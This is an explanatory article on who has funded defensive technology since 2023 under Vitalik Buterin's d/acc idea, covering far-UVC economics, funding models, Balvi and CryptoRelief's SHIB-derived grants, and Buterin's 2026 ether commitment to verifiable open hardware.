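# Who has funded defensive technology since 2023: grants, accelerators and communities in the d/acc movement

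## What defensive technology is and who pays for it

Defensive technology protects against a threat more than it helps an attacker. Common examples are clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and secure software. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that the world neglects such technology, and he named the effort to build more of it d/acc. Fortune (2023) reported that the essay responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted faster technological progress and trusted markets to deliver it.

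A small set of donors, investors and organizers now supplies defensive technology with money, founders and meeting places. They broadly share a goal but pursue it in different ways. Some donate to open research, some buy shares in startups, and some bring a few hundred people to live in one place for weeks.

### What Buterin means by d/acc

In *d/acc* (January 2025), Buterin spells out the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means that builders choose which technologies to speed up. "Defensive" means that they choose those that shift the balance from attack towards defence. "Decentralized and democratic" means that the protection must not depend on giving more power to a central authority.

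Effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to work out where giving does the most good, were writing about "differential technology development" before d/acc had a name. Buterin tells them that d/acc is a re-branding of their idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values. Many of the donors who fund work on catastrophic AI risk also come from effective altruism, so they and d/acc's funders have a common intellectual origin.

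Buterin divides defensive technology into atoms and bits. Atoms include physical and biological defence. Physical defence deals with large things, above all infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break. One of his examples is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected during the war. Biological defence deals with small things, and his examples include far-UVC, ultraviolet light of about 222 nanometres that inactivates airborne germs and that makers intend for occupied rooms. He divides bits by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers attacks where they readily agree, such as theft from a digital wallet, and includes GrapheneOS, a hardened operating system for phones. Information defence covers cases where people may disagree, such as a doubtful claim spreading online. His favourite example is Community Notes on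 the social network X (formerly Twitter), which adds a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve it.

Buterin admits that the boundaries of defensive technology are blurry. He classes nuclear weapons as favouring attackers and nuclear power as neutral, and he expects the classification of some technologies to change over time. A funder who accepts the definition still has to judge whether each project fits it.

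Two of Buterin's claims bear on who should pay. He argues first that the pursuit of profit will not find the right technologies by itself. Solar panels improved, he says, because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to fund the research. His second claim is that decentralization conflicts with how companies often earn money, which is through a point of control such as a patent, a closed codebase or a platform that customers cannot easily leave. d/acc aims to minimize such points, and Buterin concedes in *d/acc* that this "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". He still urges developers in the 2023 essay to build profitable things, but more selectively, and in 2025 he reported that several recipients of his grants were running businesses on open-source work. But he also observed that the leading projects in most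 d/acc areas, including vaccines, were proprietary, and he thought this damaged public trust.

Entrepreneur First, a startup investor founded in London, adopted the idea in 2024 under the name def/acc. Its version emphasizes defence and no longer requires decentralization. A def/acc company may therefore keep its designs private, which gives it more to sell.

### Why clean air finds few buyers

A public good is something people benefit from whether or not they pay, so sellers collect less than it is worth. A published vaccine recipe is close to a pure public good, since anyone may copy it and one laboratory's use doesn't limit another's. Clean indoor air is only partly a public good. A café owner can keep people out, but when clean air prevents a customer from catching influenza, it also protects the customer's family, who paid the café nothing. Economists call such an unpaid effect on other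 people an externality.

*A Microscopic Epidemic Model and Pandemic Prediction Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) expresses the gap mathematically for an epidemic. Let L* be the total cost to all individuals when each minimizes only his or her own cost and nobody could do better by changing course alone (a Nash equilibrium). Let L° be the lowest total cost they could reach by acting together. L° can never exceed L*, and the difference, L* − L°, is the loss of social welfare. In the epidemic model, the loss arises because infected people bear no cost for infecting others. The same calculation applies to a landlord deciding whether to buy an air cleaner.

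In 2023 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that airborne infections plausibly cost the United States $100 billion a year in deaths, medical care and lost productivity. It combined this with British estimates that more than half of airborne infections occur in 5 percent of buildings by floor area, and that raising a badly ventilated building from one or two air changes an hour to six reduces spread by 30 to 50 percent. On these figures, improving only the crowded buildings, such as airports, schools and theatres, would prevent roughly 17 percent of infections. IFP valued that at nearly $20 billion a year, five to six times the cost, which implies spending of $3 billion to $4 billion. The inputs are rough, and British buildings may be a poor guide to American ones, but even half the benefit would be well above the cost.

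Modelled returns on far-UVC lamps are higher still. *Cost–benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission* (Matysik, Christian and colleagues, 2026) simulated restaurants, offices and waiting rooms and estimated the medical, economic and quality-of-life gains from avoided infections. In an ordinary winter, the benefits were 30 to 290 times the costs in Switzerland and 10 to 110 times in Germany. In a severe pandemic, the ratios ran into the thousands. There is reason to doubt ratios this large until someone measures infections in real buildings, and Matysik and colleagues themselves call for such validation.

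*Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, a Works in Progress article by an employee of the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity, notes that most people have never heard of far-UVC lamps, though one might expect a booming market. Gavriel Kleinwaks, who works on indoor air at the non-profit 1Day Sooner, found that the manufacturers were typically on the brink of failure and that far-UVC had not yet made anyone money. A building's owner pays the whole cost of the lamps, but the benefit goes to people the owner will never bill.

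Weak evidence makes the problem worse. Visitors also catch colds elsewhere, so it is hard for a single building to show that its lamps reduced illness. Businesses ask for a cost-benefit analysis, but nobody can produce a good one without trials. Trials are expensive, and Kleinwaks warns that a research team's lamp supplier may go out of business before the team secures ethical approval and funding. US government offices have told people in the field that they want to see more private enthusiasm before investing in research.

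Air filters prevent infections, as far-UVC lamps do, and people buy them. A filter also removes dust and smoke, which its owner can confirm with a cheap particle counter. The buyer pays for a private benefit, and the public benefit comes with it. A far-UVC lamp acts only on germs and changes nothing that the buyer can see. How far sales can fund a defensive technology therefore depends a good deal on whether it also does something that buyers would want anyway.

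Poverty can also leave a product without a market. A tuberculosis specialist recalled in Time that companies had shown little interest in air-cleaning products for the disease because the buyers would have been mainly in poor countries. Companies took notice when Covid reached rich countries.

Cities once faced a similar problem with fire and solved it by law. IFP describes how building codes required owners to install fire doors, sprinklers and alarms, after which large urban fires nearly disappeared from the United States. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* places indoor air alongside fire safety and food safety as a priority public good. A code can make every owner pay for a device, but its drafters first need evidence that the device works, and someone has to fund the research.

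### Grants, equity and prizes

A grant pays for a stated piece of work, and the funder receives no repayment or share of ownership. The recipient can publish everything and let competitors use it. A grant suits a far-UVC safety trial, which no single manufacturer has much reason to finance because the results would help every manufacturer equally. But the funder must pick recipients before anyone knows the outcome, and there are no customers to tell the funder if the work was useless.

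An equity investor buys a share of a company and profits only if the company becomes worth more, which usually requires it to earn revenue. Investors can get involved before a company exists. According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, Entrepreneur First's 2024 def/acc programme paid participants a stipend for 12 weeks while they looked for co-founders and ideas, in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in the resulting company. Equity funding can grow with a business long after a grant would have run out. It also draws founders towards products that someone will pay for, although some of the people who benefit from defensive technology will not pay for it.

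With a prize, the funder names a result and pays whoever achieves it. Competitors finance their own attempts and bear the risk of failure, so teams without savings or backers tend to stay out. Kleinwaks wants a cheap, reliable far-UVC lamp with a built-in scrubber for the ozone that such lamps produce. A donor could offer a prize for one, but would have to define "reliable". Kleinwaks expected that the maker of such a lamp would have to operate as a non-profit for a long time. By December 2025, the company Aerolamp was selling a $500 lamp based on a design by the non-profit OSLUV, so charitable and commercial money can also fund the same product at different stages.

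Buterin has helped develop hybrids of these forms, mostly for open-source software. In quadratic funding, which the Ethereum donation platform Gitcoin uses, a central pool tops up small gifts. The formula adds the square roots of the gifts and squares the sum to set a project's total, so the number of donors matters far more than how much each gives. A hundred donors who give $1 each earn a project $10,000, before the organizers scale the amounts to fit the pool, while one donor who gives $100 earns it $100. In retroactive funding, a panel rewards work that has already proved useful, much like a prize but without a target set in advance.

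Buterin acknowledges that quadratic funding favored popular projects over obscure but essential software, and that retroactive funding favors people with friends on the panel. In *d/acc* he proposes a successor called "deep funding", in which jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a given result, and competing AI models extend those judgments to the thousands of pairs that jurors don't have time to review.

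### The organizations

Buterin's fund, Balvi, was paying for defensive technology before he set out the theory of d/acc. It began in 2022 with money that traces back to his 2021 gift of the joke cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, and *My techno-optimism* lists its projects, from air-quality monitors to open-source vaccines, as already under way.

| Organization | Dates | What it does | Form of its money |
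|---|---|---|---|
| Balvi | Since 2022 | Supports Covid research and pandemic defence under Buterin's direction. It requires open-source results. | Grants, from the Indian relief fund CryptoRelief and from Buterin himself |
| Entrepreneur First | Founded 2011; def/acc programme from 2024 | Selects individuals, helps them find co-founders and prepares their companies for investors. | Stipends, then equity |
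| Foresight Institute | Founded 1986 | Supports early research and runs hubs, which it calls nodes, with office space, computing power and a community. | Small grants, plus the use of a node |
| Zuzalu | Spring 2023 | Brought some hundreds of people together in Montenegro as a "pop-up city", a temporary community with shared themes. | Spending on the gathering itself |
| Edge City | Active by 2024 | Grew out of Zuzalu and runs further pop-up cities, among them one in Chiang Mai, Thailand. | Spending on gatherings, including residencies for small groups that work on one theme |
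| Focused research organizations | Proposed in 2020 | Non-profit teams that work like startups, each of which builds one scientific tool or dataset. | A fixed budget for a fixed term |
| Mainstream AI safety philanthropy | Since the mid-2010s | Pays for most work on catastrophic AI risk. The chief donors are Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. | Mostly grants to non-profits, universities and individuals |

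The way each funder provides support suggests what it thinks holds defensive technology back. Balvi gives money to projects whose results anyone can copy, which makes sense if good projects exist and lack only that kind of funding. Entrepreneur First bets that founders are scarce and that a company with customers will spread a defence further than a laboratory that depends on donations. The Foresight Institute combines modest sums with desks, computers and colleagues, which suits researchers whose work is too early or too unusual for a large institution.

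Organizers of pop-up cities think people in different fields need more chances to get to know each other. A vaccine developer and a cryptographer, for example, may need to live together for weeks before they find a common project. Buterin adds in *d/acc* that crypto communities are good places to test tools that only work on whole groups, such as protection against infection, because their members are used to doing things together. Focused research organizations respond to the complaint that some tools need more engineers than a university laboratory can keep together but would probably earn too little for a startup.

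Mainstream AI safety donors try to fund what would most reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, which may be research on AI models or public policy work rather than a device that protects people directly. People in this camp also argued that defences that take decades to build will arrive too late if superintelligent AI is only a few years away. Buterin found this the most compelling objection to the 2023 essay.

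## Balvi and cryptocurrency gifts for pandemic defence

Most of Balvi's money traces back to a publicity stunt by Ryoshi, the anonymous developer who created Shiba Inu (SHIB) as a parody of the joke cryptocurrency Dogecoin. Ryoshi sent Buterin half of all SHIB tokens, unsolicited. Anyone who knows the address of a crypto wallet can send coins to it. Eric Wall, a Swedish trader and software engineer, explained in DL News' *Vitalik's $1bn crypto maze* that developers send Buterin coins in the hope that he will use them in any way, which would give the coins legitimacy.

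In May 2021 Buterin sent 50.7 trillion SHIB, about 5 percent of the total supply, to CryptoRelief. Sandeep Nailwal, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Polygon, had started the fund a few weeks earlier, during India's second wave of Covid. Buterin had already given it nearly $400,000 of the token Maker and $1.9 million of ether, Ethereum's currency. He gave another share of the SHIB to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. He then destroyed most of the rest, worth more than $6 billion on paper according to Haig, in *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics*.

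Accounts of the gift often conflate four very different amounts: the market value of the tokens on the day Buterin sent them, the dollars raised by selling them, the sums he and Nailwal later pledged to research, and the grants recipients received.

### From SHIB to dollars

On the day of the gift, CryptoRelief's SHIB had a face value of $1.02 billion, which is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest trading price. Buterin did not expect buyers to pay that price for every token. "After you sell $1 million worth you're gonna crash it," he said on a podcast the following month.

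People who already owned SHIB worried about the same thing. Fortune (2021) reported that a member of CryptoRelief's team told them the fund was looking for a way to use the money without harming small investors. The fund turned to Wintermute, a London market maker (a firm that continuously trades an asset so that others can buy and sell it). Wintermute offered to sell the tokens in batches, at cost. Its chief executive, Evgeny Gaevoy, thought the sales could recover at most about half of the tokens' face value.

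He was roughly right. Wintermute sold the last 10.1 trillion tokens for $76.2 million in September 2021, according to AMBCrypto's *India*. Those tokens had a face value of about $204 million on the day of the gift. DL News saw a receipt that listed proceeds of $463.9 million for the whole sale, or 45 percent of face value. The fund received this money in USDC, a stablecoin whose issuer aims to keep its price at one dollar.

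Getting the money to Indian hospitals and charities took longer. Nailwal told The Block (*How India's Crypto Covid Relief Fund is cashing out*, 2021) that he had set up a company in Dubai because an Indian one would have had to verify every donor's identity. The Dubai company sold stablecoins for dollars and wired the dollars to Indian charities licensed to accept foreign donations. By mid-June 2021 it had granted just over $13 million. Nailwal attributed the delay to checking each charity. He would have liked to spend the whole fund on vaccination, but India did not then allow private groups to buy or give the vaccines.

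By July 2022 CryptoRelief had made 83 grants totalling $58 million to 60 organizations. The largest was $15 million to UNICEF for vaccinations. A rural charity in Dungarpur, in northwest India, received $51,800, a third of its annual budget, and spent it on generators and oxygen equipment that its founder credits with saving at least 20 lives. DL News traced 57 of the 60 recipients, and all 57 confirmed receiving their money. CryptoRelief then made no grants for eight months, until it gave $430,563 for boat clinics in northeast India in March 2023, according to DL News' *India Covid fund doles out long awaited payment from Buterin’s $1b donation*.

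### The money that went back to Buterin

In January 2022 CryptoRelief sent $100 million in USDC to Buterin. Nailwal gave a legal reason for the transfer in a statement carried by Man's World India's *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin Gets $100 Million ‘Cashback’ After Donation*, saying that as an Indian citizen handling money from abroad he had to be "extra cautious" about every project. Buterin could decide faster because he isn't Indian. He announced that he would consult science advisers and spend the money on riskier research and relief projects around the world, and he co-founded Balvi to do it.

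Buterin and Nailwal pledged another $100 million in June 2023. Unchained reported that $90 million came from CryptoRelief's SHIB proceeds and $10 million from Buterin personally. It also put CryptoRelief's crypto holdings at about $293 million. That figure probably predates the transfer, because subtracting $90 million leaves $203 million, which is consistent with Haig's report that the fund still had more than $200 million for work in India.

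CryptoRelief therefore returned $190 million to Buterin in two transfers, or 41 percent of what the SHIB had sold for. His own $10 million brought the amount pledged to research to $200 million. By then, Indian charities had received about $58 million. Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research* (2023) described the fund as having disbursed hundreds of millions of dollars, which was true only if the transfers to Buterin were counted.

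### How Balvi chooses

Balvi has published little about its procedure, but its grantees describe its purpose in almost the same words, which presumably came from Balvi. The University of Connecticut says Balvi exists to get money quickly to valuable Covid projects that institutional and commercial funders tend to overlook. Kelly Blake, writing for the University of Maryland, adds that funders pass over such projects because they seem too early or too "outside the box".

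The Patient-Led Research Collaborative is a recipient that an ordinary funder might have turned down. Its volunteer researchers have had Long Covid, symptoms that persist for weeks or years after an infection, and met through an online support group. The group's *Balvi Funding Press Release* (2022) announced $3 million from Balvi. The group kept $1 million for its own studies, including one on the effects of catching Covid again, and set aside $2 million for biomedical projects that a panel of patient-researchers would choose.

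Balvi gave $9.4 million to Donald Milton at the University of Maryland, who studies how respiratory viruses spread between people. Milton wanted to remove the obstacles to wider use of germicidal ultraviolet light, which includes far-UVC. This work was less unusual, but it lacked a natural sponsor for the same reason that far-UVC safety trials do. Some medical buildings already had germicidal lamps, and Milton had written that they could kill half the germs floating in a room every two minutes or less.

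Buterin and Nailwal also ask for "maximal viable open-source". Under this condition, UC San Diego agreed to publish Balvi-funded research in open-access journals, put the data online, and release the intellectual property in equipment developed with the money into the public domain.

It is harder to apply to a company. Varro makes sensors that detect viruses in breath and indoor air, and it holds an exclusive licence to the underlying technology from Washington University in St. Louis. In October 2024 it accepted $20 million from Buterin through Kanro, a second fund he had set up the year before, and committed to opening its platform to everyone. Kanro took no shares. In effect, Buterin paid Varro to give up the kind of control that, as he concedes, many businesses rely on for their income. Varro's announcement did not specify which designs it would release or when, and the word "viable"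 leaves much open to negotiation.

Little is public about who makes Balvi's funding decisions. A recipient told DL News that a group of volunteers based in Singapore ran it. After June 2023 Buterin managed the second $100 million from a multi-signature wallet, which releases money only when several people approve. Neither detail shows who reads the proposals or how often Buterin follows his advisers.

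### The known grants

Most of what is known about individual grants comes from the recipients' announcements, but Buterin also posted lists of grants on Twitter in 2022. Gfinity Esports' *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB donation funds Long Covid research, masks and more* (2022) summarized his September list, which covered air quality in Arizona schools, an app that tracks carbon dioxide, Covid tests, masks and open-source software for analysing outbreaks. The article gave no amounts for these.

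Other grants are known only from a company profile or a scientific paper. PopVax, a vaccine company in Hyderabad, named Balvi as a funder in a November 2024 announcement that The Week (2024) carried, again without an amount. Elsewhere, PopVax says Balvi and the Gates Foundation together contributed $20 million to its Covid vaccine. In *Performance of an Autonomous Sanitary Sterilisation Ultraviolet Machine (ASSUM) on terminal disinfection*, Herrera, Roca and colleagues thank Balvi for funding a test of an ultraviolet machine in operating theatres and patients' rooms in Barcelona. That grant does not seem to be in any list Buterin announced.

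The table gives the grants that can be identified. Kanro paid for two of them, as marked, and Balvi paid for the others.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | RaDVaC | $2.5 million | Open-source vaccine designs |
| April 2022 | Patient-Led Research Collaborative | $3 million | Long Covid studies, and grants chosen by patients |
| 2022 | University of New South Wales | $4 million | EPIWATCH, which searches public online sources for early signs of outbreaks |
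| September 2022 | PolyBio Research Foundation | $15 million | Long Covid research by a group of universities |
| 2022 | University of Maryland | $9.4 million | Germicidal ultraviolet |
| By early 2023 | An Indian manufacturer | $1 million | Air filters |
| Not stated | University of Connecticut | $300,000 | Do-it-yourself air purifiers for schools and shelters |
| March 2023 | UC San Diego | $15 million | The Airborne Institute, which studies how germs and pollutants survive and travel in air |
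| November 2023 | PolyBio Research Foundation | $15 million (Kanro) | A second phase of Long Covid research, with clinical trials |
| October 2024 | Varro | $20 million (Kanro) | Open-source sensors for airborne viruses |
| By November 2024 | PopVax | Not disclosed | An open-source Covid vaccine |
| Not stated | Researchers in Barcelona | Not disclosed | Ultraviolet disinfection of hospital rooms |

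The disclosed amounts total $85.2 million. About 54 percent went to cleaner air and to studying or detecting airborne germs, and about 39 percent went to Long Covid. Vaccine designs and outbreak monitoring received the remaining 8 percent, though the vaccine share would be higher if PopVax's grant were public.

Kanro's $15 million gift to PolyBio, a non-profit that studies chronic illness after infection, is easy to count twice. The Sick Times' *PolyBio announces $15 million in Long Covid research funding* (2024) reported a new round of research funding in February 2024, three months after the gift. PolyBio was almost certainly distributing Kanro's money. On this reading, its total from Buterin is $30 million, not $45 million.

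The few grants on record from 2024 to 2026 suggest that Balvi's interests extend beyond Covid. Varro's sensors also detect other pathogens, and PopVax is working on vaccines for tuberculosis, malaria and hepatitis C. PopVax has other donors and investors too. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax’s Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* reported in March 2026 that the company's founder, Soham Sankaran, had thanked the Gates Foundation and Coefficient Giving alongside Balvi. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had become one of its first outside shareholders. Sankaran has no background in biology and had started with less than $50,000, so PopVax fits Balvi's description of an overlooked project well. Nobody has shown that Balvi's support attracted the larger funders.

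### The case Buterin and Nailwal make

Buterin's main argument for research over relief is that pandemics cross borders. "Covid and future pandemics are a global problem that requires a global solution," he wrote when he announced the second $100 million. An air-cleaning method that works in Maryland should also work in Mumbai, and if the results are open, an Indian manufacturer can use them without paying for a licence. On this view, funding a laboratory abroad can help more Indians than another delivery of oxygen equipment.

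He also has a political reason for preferring technology to restrictions. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin pledges millions for COVID-19, future pandemic research* (2023) quotes him as wanting public health measures that "respect people's rights and freedoms" and leave people with lives they enjoy. Unlike a lockdown, clean air would protect people while still letting them meet. When he funded the purifiers in Connecticut, he described them as a way to deal with pandemics without disrupting normal life.

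Buterin compares clean air to the clean water that ended cholera epidemics in many cities. The comparison supports the technology more than his way of funding it. Cities and governments built most of the waterworks, using taxes and laws that private donors could not have imposed. Balvi's grants can pay for the evidence that clean-air laws would need, but a $200 million fund is far too small to pay for air-cleaning equipment in the world's crowded buildings.

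Nailwal based his case on what he had seen of the first grants. When he released the $90 million in June 2023, he wrote that he was "very happy with some of the projects" and that some of them needed another push to finish. Early research often runs out of money before reaching a useful result, and a funder who knows a project can renew a grant faster than a new funder can assess it. But Nailwal did not say which projects had disappointed him. He and Buterin had backed the programme from the beginning, and neither cited an outside review.

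### One donor's judgement, and its weight on Covid

Balvi can act quickly because it does not need the agreement of a large committee, but this also means that Buterin can direct a lot of money on a mistaken belief before anyone stops him. He has not answered this objection directly. In 2024, however, he told creators of joke coins who were sending him some of their supply that he would rather they gave to charity themselves and involved their communities in the decisions (The Daily Hodl, 2024). Balvi has also delegated some of its choices. The patients at Patient-Led Research Collaborative award their $2 million without asking Buterin, and PolyBio spreads its money over dozens of laboratories.

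These arrangements shared the choice of projects more widely than the choice of subject, as Long Covid research illustrates. Cyprus Mail's *Top scientists join forces to study leading theory behind long COVID* (2022) reported on the first gift to PolyBio's research group. Amy Proal, who leads PolyBio's science, said researchers first needed to find out whether patients still had the virus in their bodies. By June 2023 Buterin thought there was strong evidence that persistent virus was the "deep cause" of the illness. Five months later PolyBio Research Foundation (2023) announced the second gift, and Proal now said the mechanisms of Long Covid were "not a mystery".

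Over a third of the disclosed total, $30 million, went to a group organized around a single explanation. That may be justified, because finding out whether virus remains in patients' tissue requires expensive biopsies and shared samples, and the result would be useful even if it disproved that explanation. But a government agency would probably have divided the same sum among several explanations, and Buterin has published no reason for not doing so.

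Long Covid is also an odd priority for a fund that wants to prepare for the next pandemic, because a treatment for it may do nothing against a different disease, whereas an air cleaner works against influenza, Covid and many still unknown viruses. Blockworks reported Buterin's reply that Long Covid carries "the most salient risks" of those that remain. American health authorities estimated in 2022 that almost one in five adults who had had Covid was affected, so many people already needed help. Treating Long Covid and preparing for a pandemic also overlap a little. Part of the second PolyBio gift paid for air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light in a New York clinic for Long Covid patients, for whom reinfection would be especially harmful.

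Another complaint is that Buterin gave his SHIB to an emergency appeal for India, yet organizations in the United States received more than 90 percent of the disclosed research money. DL News found only two Indian recipients among the grants that Balvi had declared by early 2023: the air-filter manufacturer and a maker of Covid tests. PopVax has since joined them. Buterin has responded that work in India remains "a key part of the solution", and CryptoRelief kept more than $200 million for it. The SHIB was also his to give, but research that would take years could not help families who needed oxygen in May 2021.

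### Dependence on token prices

A cryptocurrency gift can lose half its value between its announcement and its sale, as the SHIB given to CryptoRelief did. The loss was smaller than it looks, since nobody could ever have sold the SHIB for $1.02 billion. Once CryptoRelief had converted the tokens into stablecoins, a fall in SHIB's price no longer affected its funds, and the first $100 million that reached Balvi was already in USDC. Price risk therefore affected how much money was available in 2021 but did not threaten the grants Balvi promised later.

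Each new gift of tokens carries the same danger. In October 2024 Buterin sold 10 billion units of MOODENG, a coin named after a baby hippopotamus in a Thai zoo, for about 309 ether. He sent 260 ether to Kanro for technology against airborne disease. He kept another 40 billion units with a face value of $4.3 million, a figure that calls for the same caution as the value of SHIB in 2021. The timing of such windfalls depends on speculators' enthusiasm and is unrelated to when laboratories need to pay their staff. Buterin's 2026 commitment to secure hardware and private software is in ether, whose price also swings.

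All the money CryptoRelief made from SHIB came from people who bought the token. Some holders blamed the sale for their losses, and one wrote to the fund's volunteers that people were watching their life savings melt. Wall argued that the gift made SHIB more respectable than it deserved to be, which led more people to put money into it. CryptoRelief responded by selling slowly. One volunteer told DL News that "the aim was not to maximise profits" but to convert the tokens responsibly. Selling slowly protected holders from a sudden crash, but it could not make a joke token a sound investment.

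### What Balvi has spent in total

CryptoRelief's accounts roughly balance. It received $464 million from the SHIB and nearly $11 million from other donors. By February 2023 it had granted $58 million, returned $100 million to Buterin, and held about $274 million in cryptocurrency and $41 million in a Puerto Rican bank, for a total of about $473 million. Changes in coin prices and bank fees could explain the difference of about $2 million. DL News also found that $1.5 million had passed through a wallet belonging to Alameda Research, the trading firm connected to the collapsed exchange FTX. Those transfers took place in April 2021, before the SHIB gift, so the money cannot have come from that gift.

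A rough match is weaker evidence than an audit. Nailwal said in January 2023 that CryptoRelief was working with a major audit firm. Two weeks later, a colleague said CryptoRelief was in talks with several firms and had not signed an agreement. DL News reported that Nailwal had still not named the auditor or given a date for the accounts when grants resumed that spring.

Balvi's accounts are harder to follow. In early 2023 DL News counted $38.4 million in grants that Buterin had declared on Twitter. The grants in the table up to that point come to about $35 million, so the table probably misses little of what he had announced. But by then more than $96 million of the original $100 million had left Balvi's wallet, and about $58 million of that matched no declared grant. A public blockchain records each transfer and the address that received it, but not its purpose. Balvi may have made grants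 without announcing them, as it apparently did in Barcelona, or moved money to another account to pay for later work. Buterin did not respond to DL News's request for comment.

Varro stated in October 2024 that Balvi and Kanro had distributed "over $400 million" worldwide, mainly to poorer countries. This is twice the $200 million that Buterin and Nailwal had publicly pledged to research, and nearly five times the disclosed grants. Adding CryptoRelief's $58 million in India would bring the pledges only to $258 million. Varro gave no breakdown. Buterin may have given much more of his own money than he announced, or the figure may include gifts outside pandemic research. The known recipients also do not fit the emphasis on poorer countries, although the recipients of the undisclosed grants might be quite different.

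It is also unclear how Buterin divided the June 2023 money between Balvi and Kanro, or how much remains in either fund. The best-supported figure is the $85.2 million in disclosed grants, which is a minimum. It counts the amounts that donors and recipients announced, some of which may have arrived in instalments, and no public record shows how much the laboratories have spent.

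## Buterin's grants for secure hardware and private software

Buterin also funds defences against digital attacks. On 30 January 2026 he announced that he had withdrawn 16,384 ether from staking, the practice of locking up ether to help run the Ethereum network and earn a yield. He planned to spend it over several years on an "open-source, secure and verifiable full stack" of software and hardware, as quoted by Crypto Valley Journal. The fields he named included finance, messaging, operating systems, secure chips and biotechnology. Yellow's *Vitalik Buterin Withdraws $45M In ETH To Fund Open-Source Infrastructure Projects* put the value at about $45 million. Balvi's money had come mostly from the proceeds of a joke coin, but this ether was Buterin's own and equalled about 7 percent of what he held at the start of February.

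### What the ether was worth

Buterin had promised 16,384 ether, so the dollar value depended on when he sold. He started selling on 5 February and by the end of the month had sold 17,196 ether for about $35 million, 812 ether more than he had promised. The dollar values in the table are 16,384 ether multiplied by prices taken or calculated from the two reports above and from Basis Desk's *Vitalik Buterin Details Open-Source Chip Design Stack* (2026), which listed the November price.

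| Date in 2026 | Price of one ether | Value of 16,384 ether |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January, announcement | About $2,750 | $45 million |
| 5 February, average of the first sales | $2,228 | $36.5 million |
| February, average of all sales | About $2,035 | $33.3 million |
| 23 February | $1,875 | $30.7 million |
| 26 November | $1,699 | $27.8 million |

The commitment therefore raised about a quarter less than the headline figure. Buterin's own selling explains little of the loss. Traders exchanged about $17 billion of ether and its derivatives every day, so his month of sales came to 0.2 percent of one day's volume. He also sold in lots of 7 to 70 ether through CoW Protocol, an exchange service that settles trades in batches, which makes it harder for bots to spot a large order and trade ahead of it.

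*Who Is Vitalik Buterin?* (Rivas, 2026) puts Buterin's holdings at about 224,000 ether in late November, the same as after the February sales, so he seems to have sold all the ether he had committed by the end of February. If he kept the proceeds in dollars or stablecoins, the later fall in ether's price to $1,699 did not reduce the money available to his grantees.

He is also looking for ways to stake ether and give away the yield, which Crypto Valley Journal put at about 2.8 percent a year. Staking all 224,000 ether would produce roughly 6,300 ether annually, or about $10.7 million at the November price. This income would last longer than the proceeds of a single sale, though its dollar value would still depend on the price of ether.

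### The Ethereum Foundation's "mild austerity"

The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports the network's development, was starting several years of lower spending to make its money last while protecting work on the core protocol. Buterin called this "mild austerity" and described the 16,384 ether as his share of the effort. He would personally take on work that might at another time have been the foundation's "special projects".

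Some of the $45 million may therefore replace money that the foundation would have spent anyway. It is hard to tell how much, because no public list shows which projects moved to him. The money for air-quality sensors and biotechnology is more likely to be new, because a blockchain foundation would have less reason to pay for those than for secure chips, which protect the keys to its users' coins.

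### Why a buyer cannot check a chip

Software or hardware is verifiable if someone other than its maker can confirm that it does what the maker claims. For software, the developer publishes the source code so that auditors can read it. If the build is also reproducible, anyone can compile the code and get a file identical, bit for bit, to the one on users' phones. This rules out a hidden difference between the published code and the program people run, so a single audit covers every copy, though it may still miss bugs.

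Chips go through more steps. An engineer describes the logic in a language such as Verilog. Software translates the description into logic gates, then places the gates and wires on the silicon. This produces a layout file, usually in GDS format, that gives the shapes on every layer. A factory, called a foundry, makes the chip from that file. Three companies supply most of the design software, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Changing the Chip Industry*.

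Buterin wrote about this process in an essay of 26 November 2026. Published Verilog code lets another team build a chip with the same function, but it does not contain the geometry that an inspector would compare with a finished chip, as CoinGape's *Vitalik Warns Hardware Security Cannot Be Verified Without Open-Source Physical Chip Designs* explains. Buterin therefore wants makers to publish the GDS files too, which contain that geometry. Flashbots, a company that researches how Ethereum blocks are built, had already written in *Trustless TEE update. August 24* that many supposedly open hardware projects release only design code.

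An inspector with the layout still has to see inside the chip, because the package reveals almost nothing and a good clone may look the same. In March 2023 the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang proposed a method called IRIS. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a camera can photograph a chip through its back, even after a manufacturer has soldered it into a device. Huang wrote in *Name that Ware, January 2023*, a post on his blog bunniestudios, that the method would probably reveal an added block of memory or extra output circuits. An attacker who can't add much memory has fewer ways to alter a processor unnoticed.

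However, infrared images are too blurred to show individual transistors. When Huang photographed a memory block for bunniestudios in 2026, he could barely count the columns and had to infer the rows. Detecting subtler tampering requires an ion beam to cut into the chip and an electron microscope to photograph what the beam exposes. Minfin's *Чипи можуть красти криптовалюту непомітно* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Buterin's essay, says that such methods are expensive and sometimes destroy the chip.

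Inspectors who destroy the chips they test can't be certain about the ones they leave intact. Suppose attackers have altered a share p of a large batch and inspectors destroy n chips at random. The chance that they find at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If one chip in a hundred is altered, destroying a hundred gives a 63 percent chance of finding one. If the attackers replaced only the chip in one journalist's phone, sampling the factory's output would almost certainly miss it.

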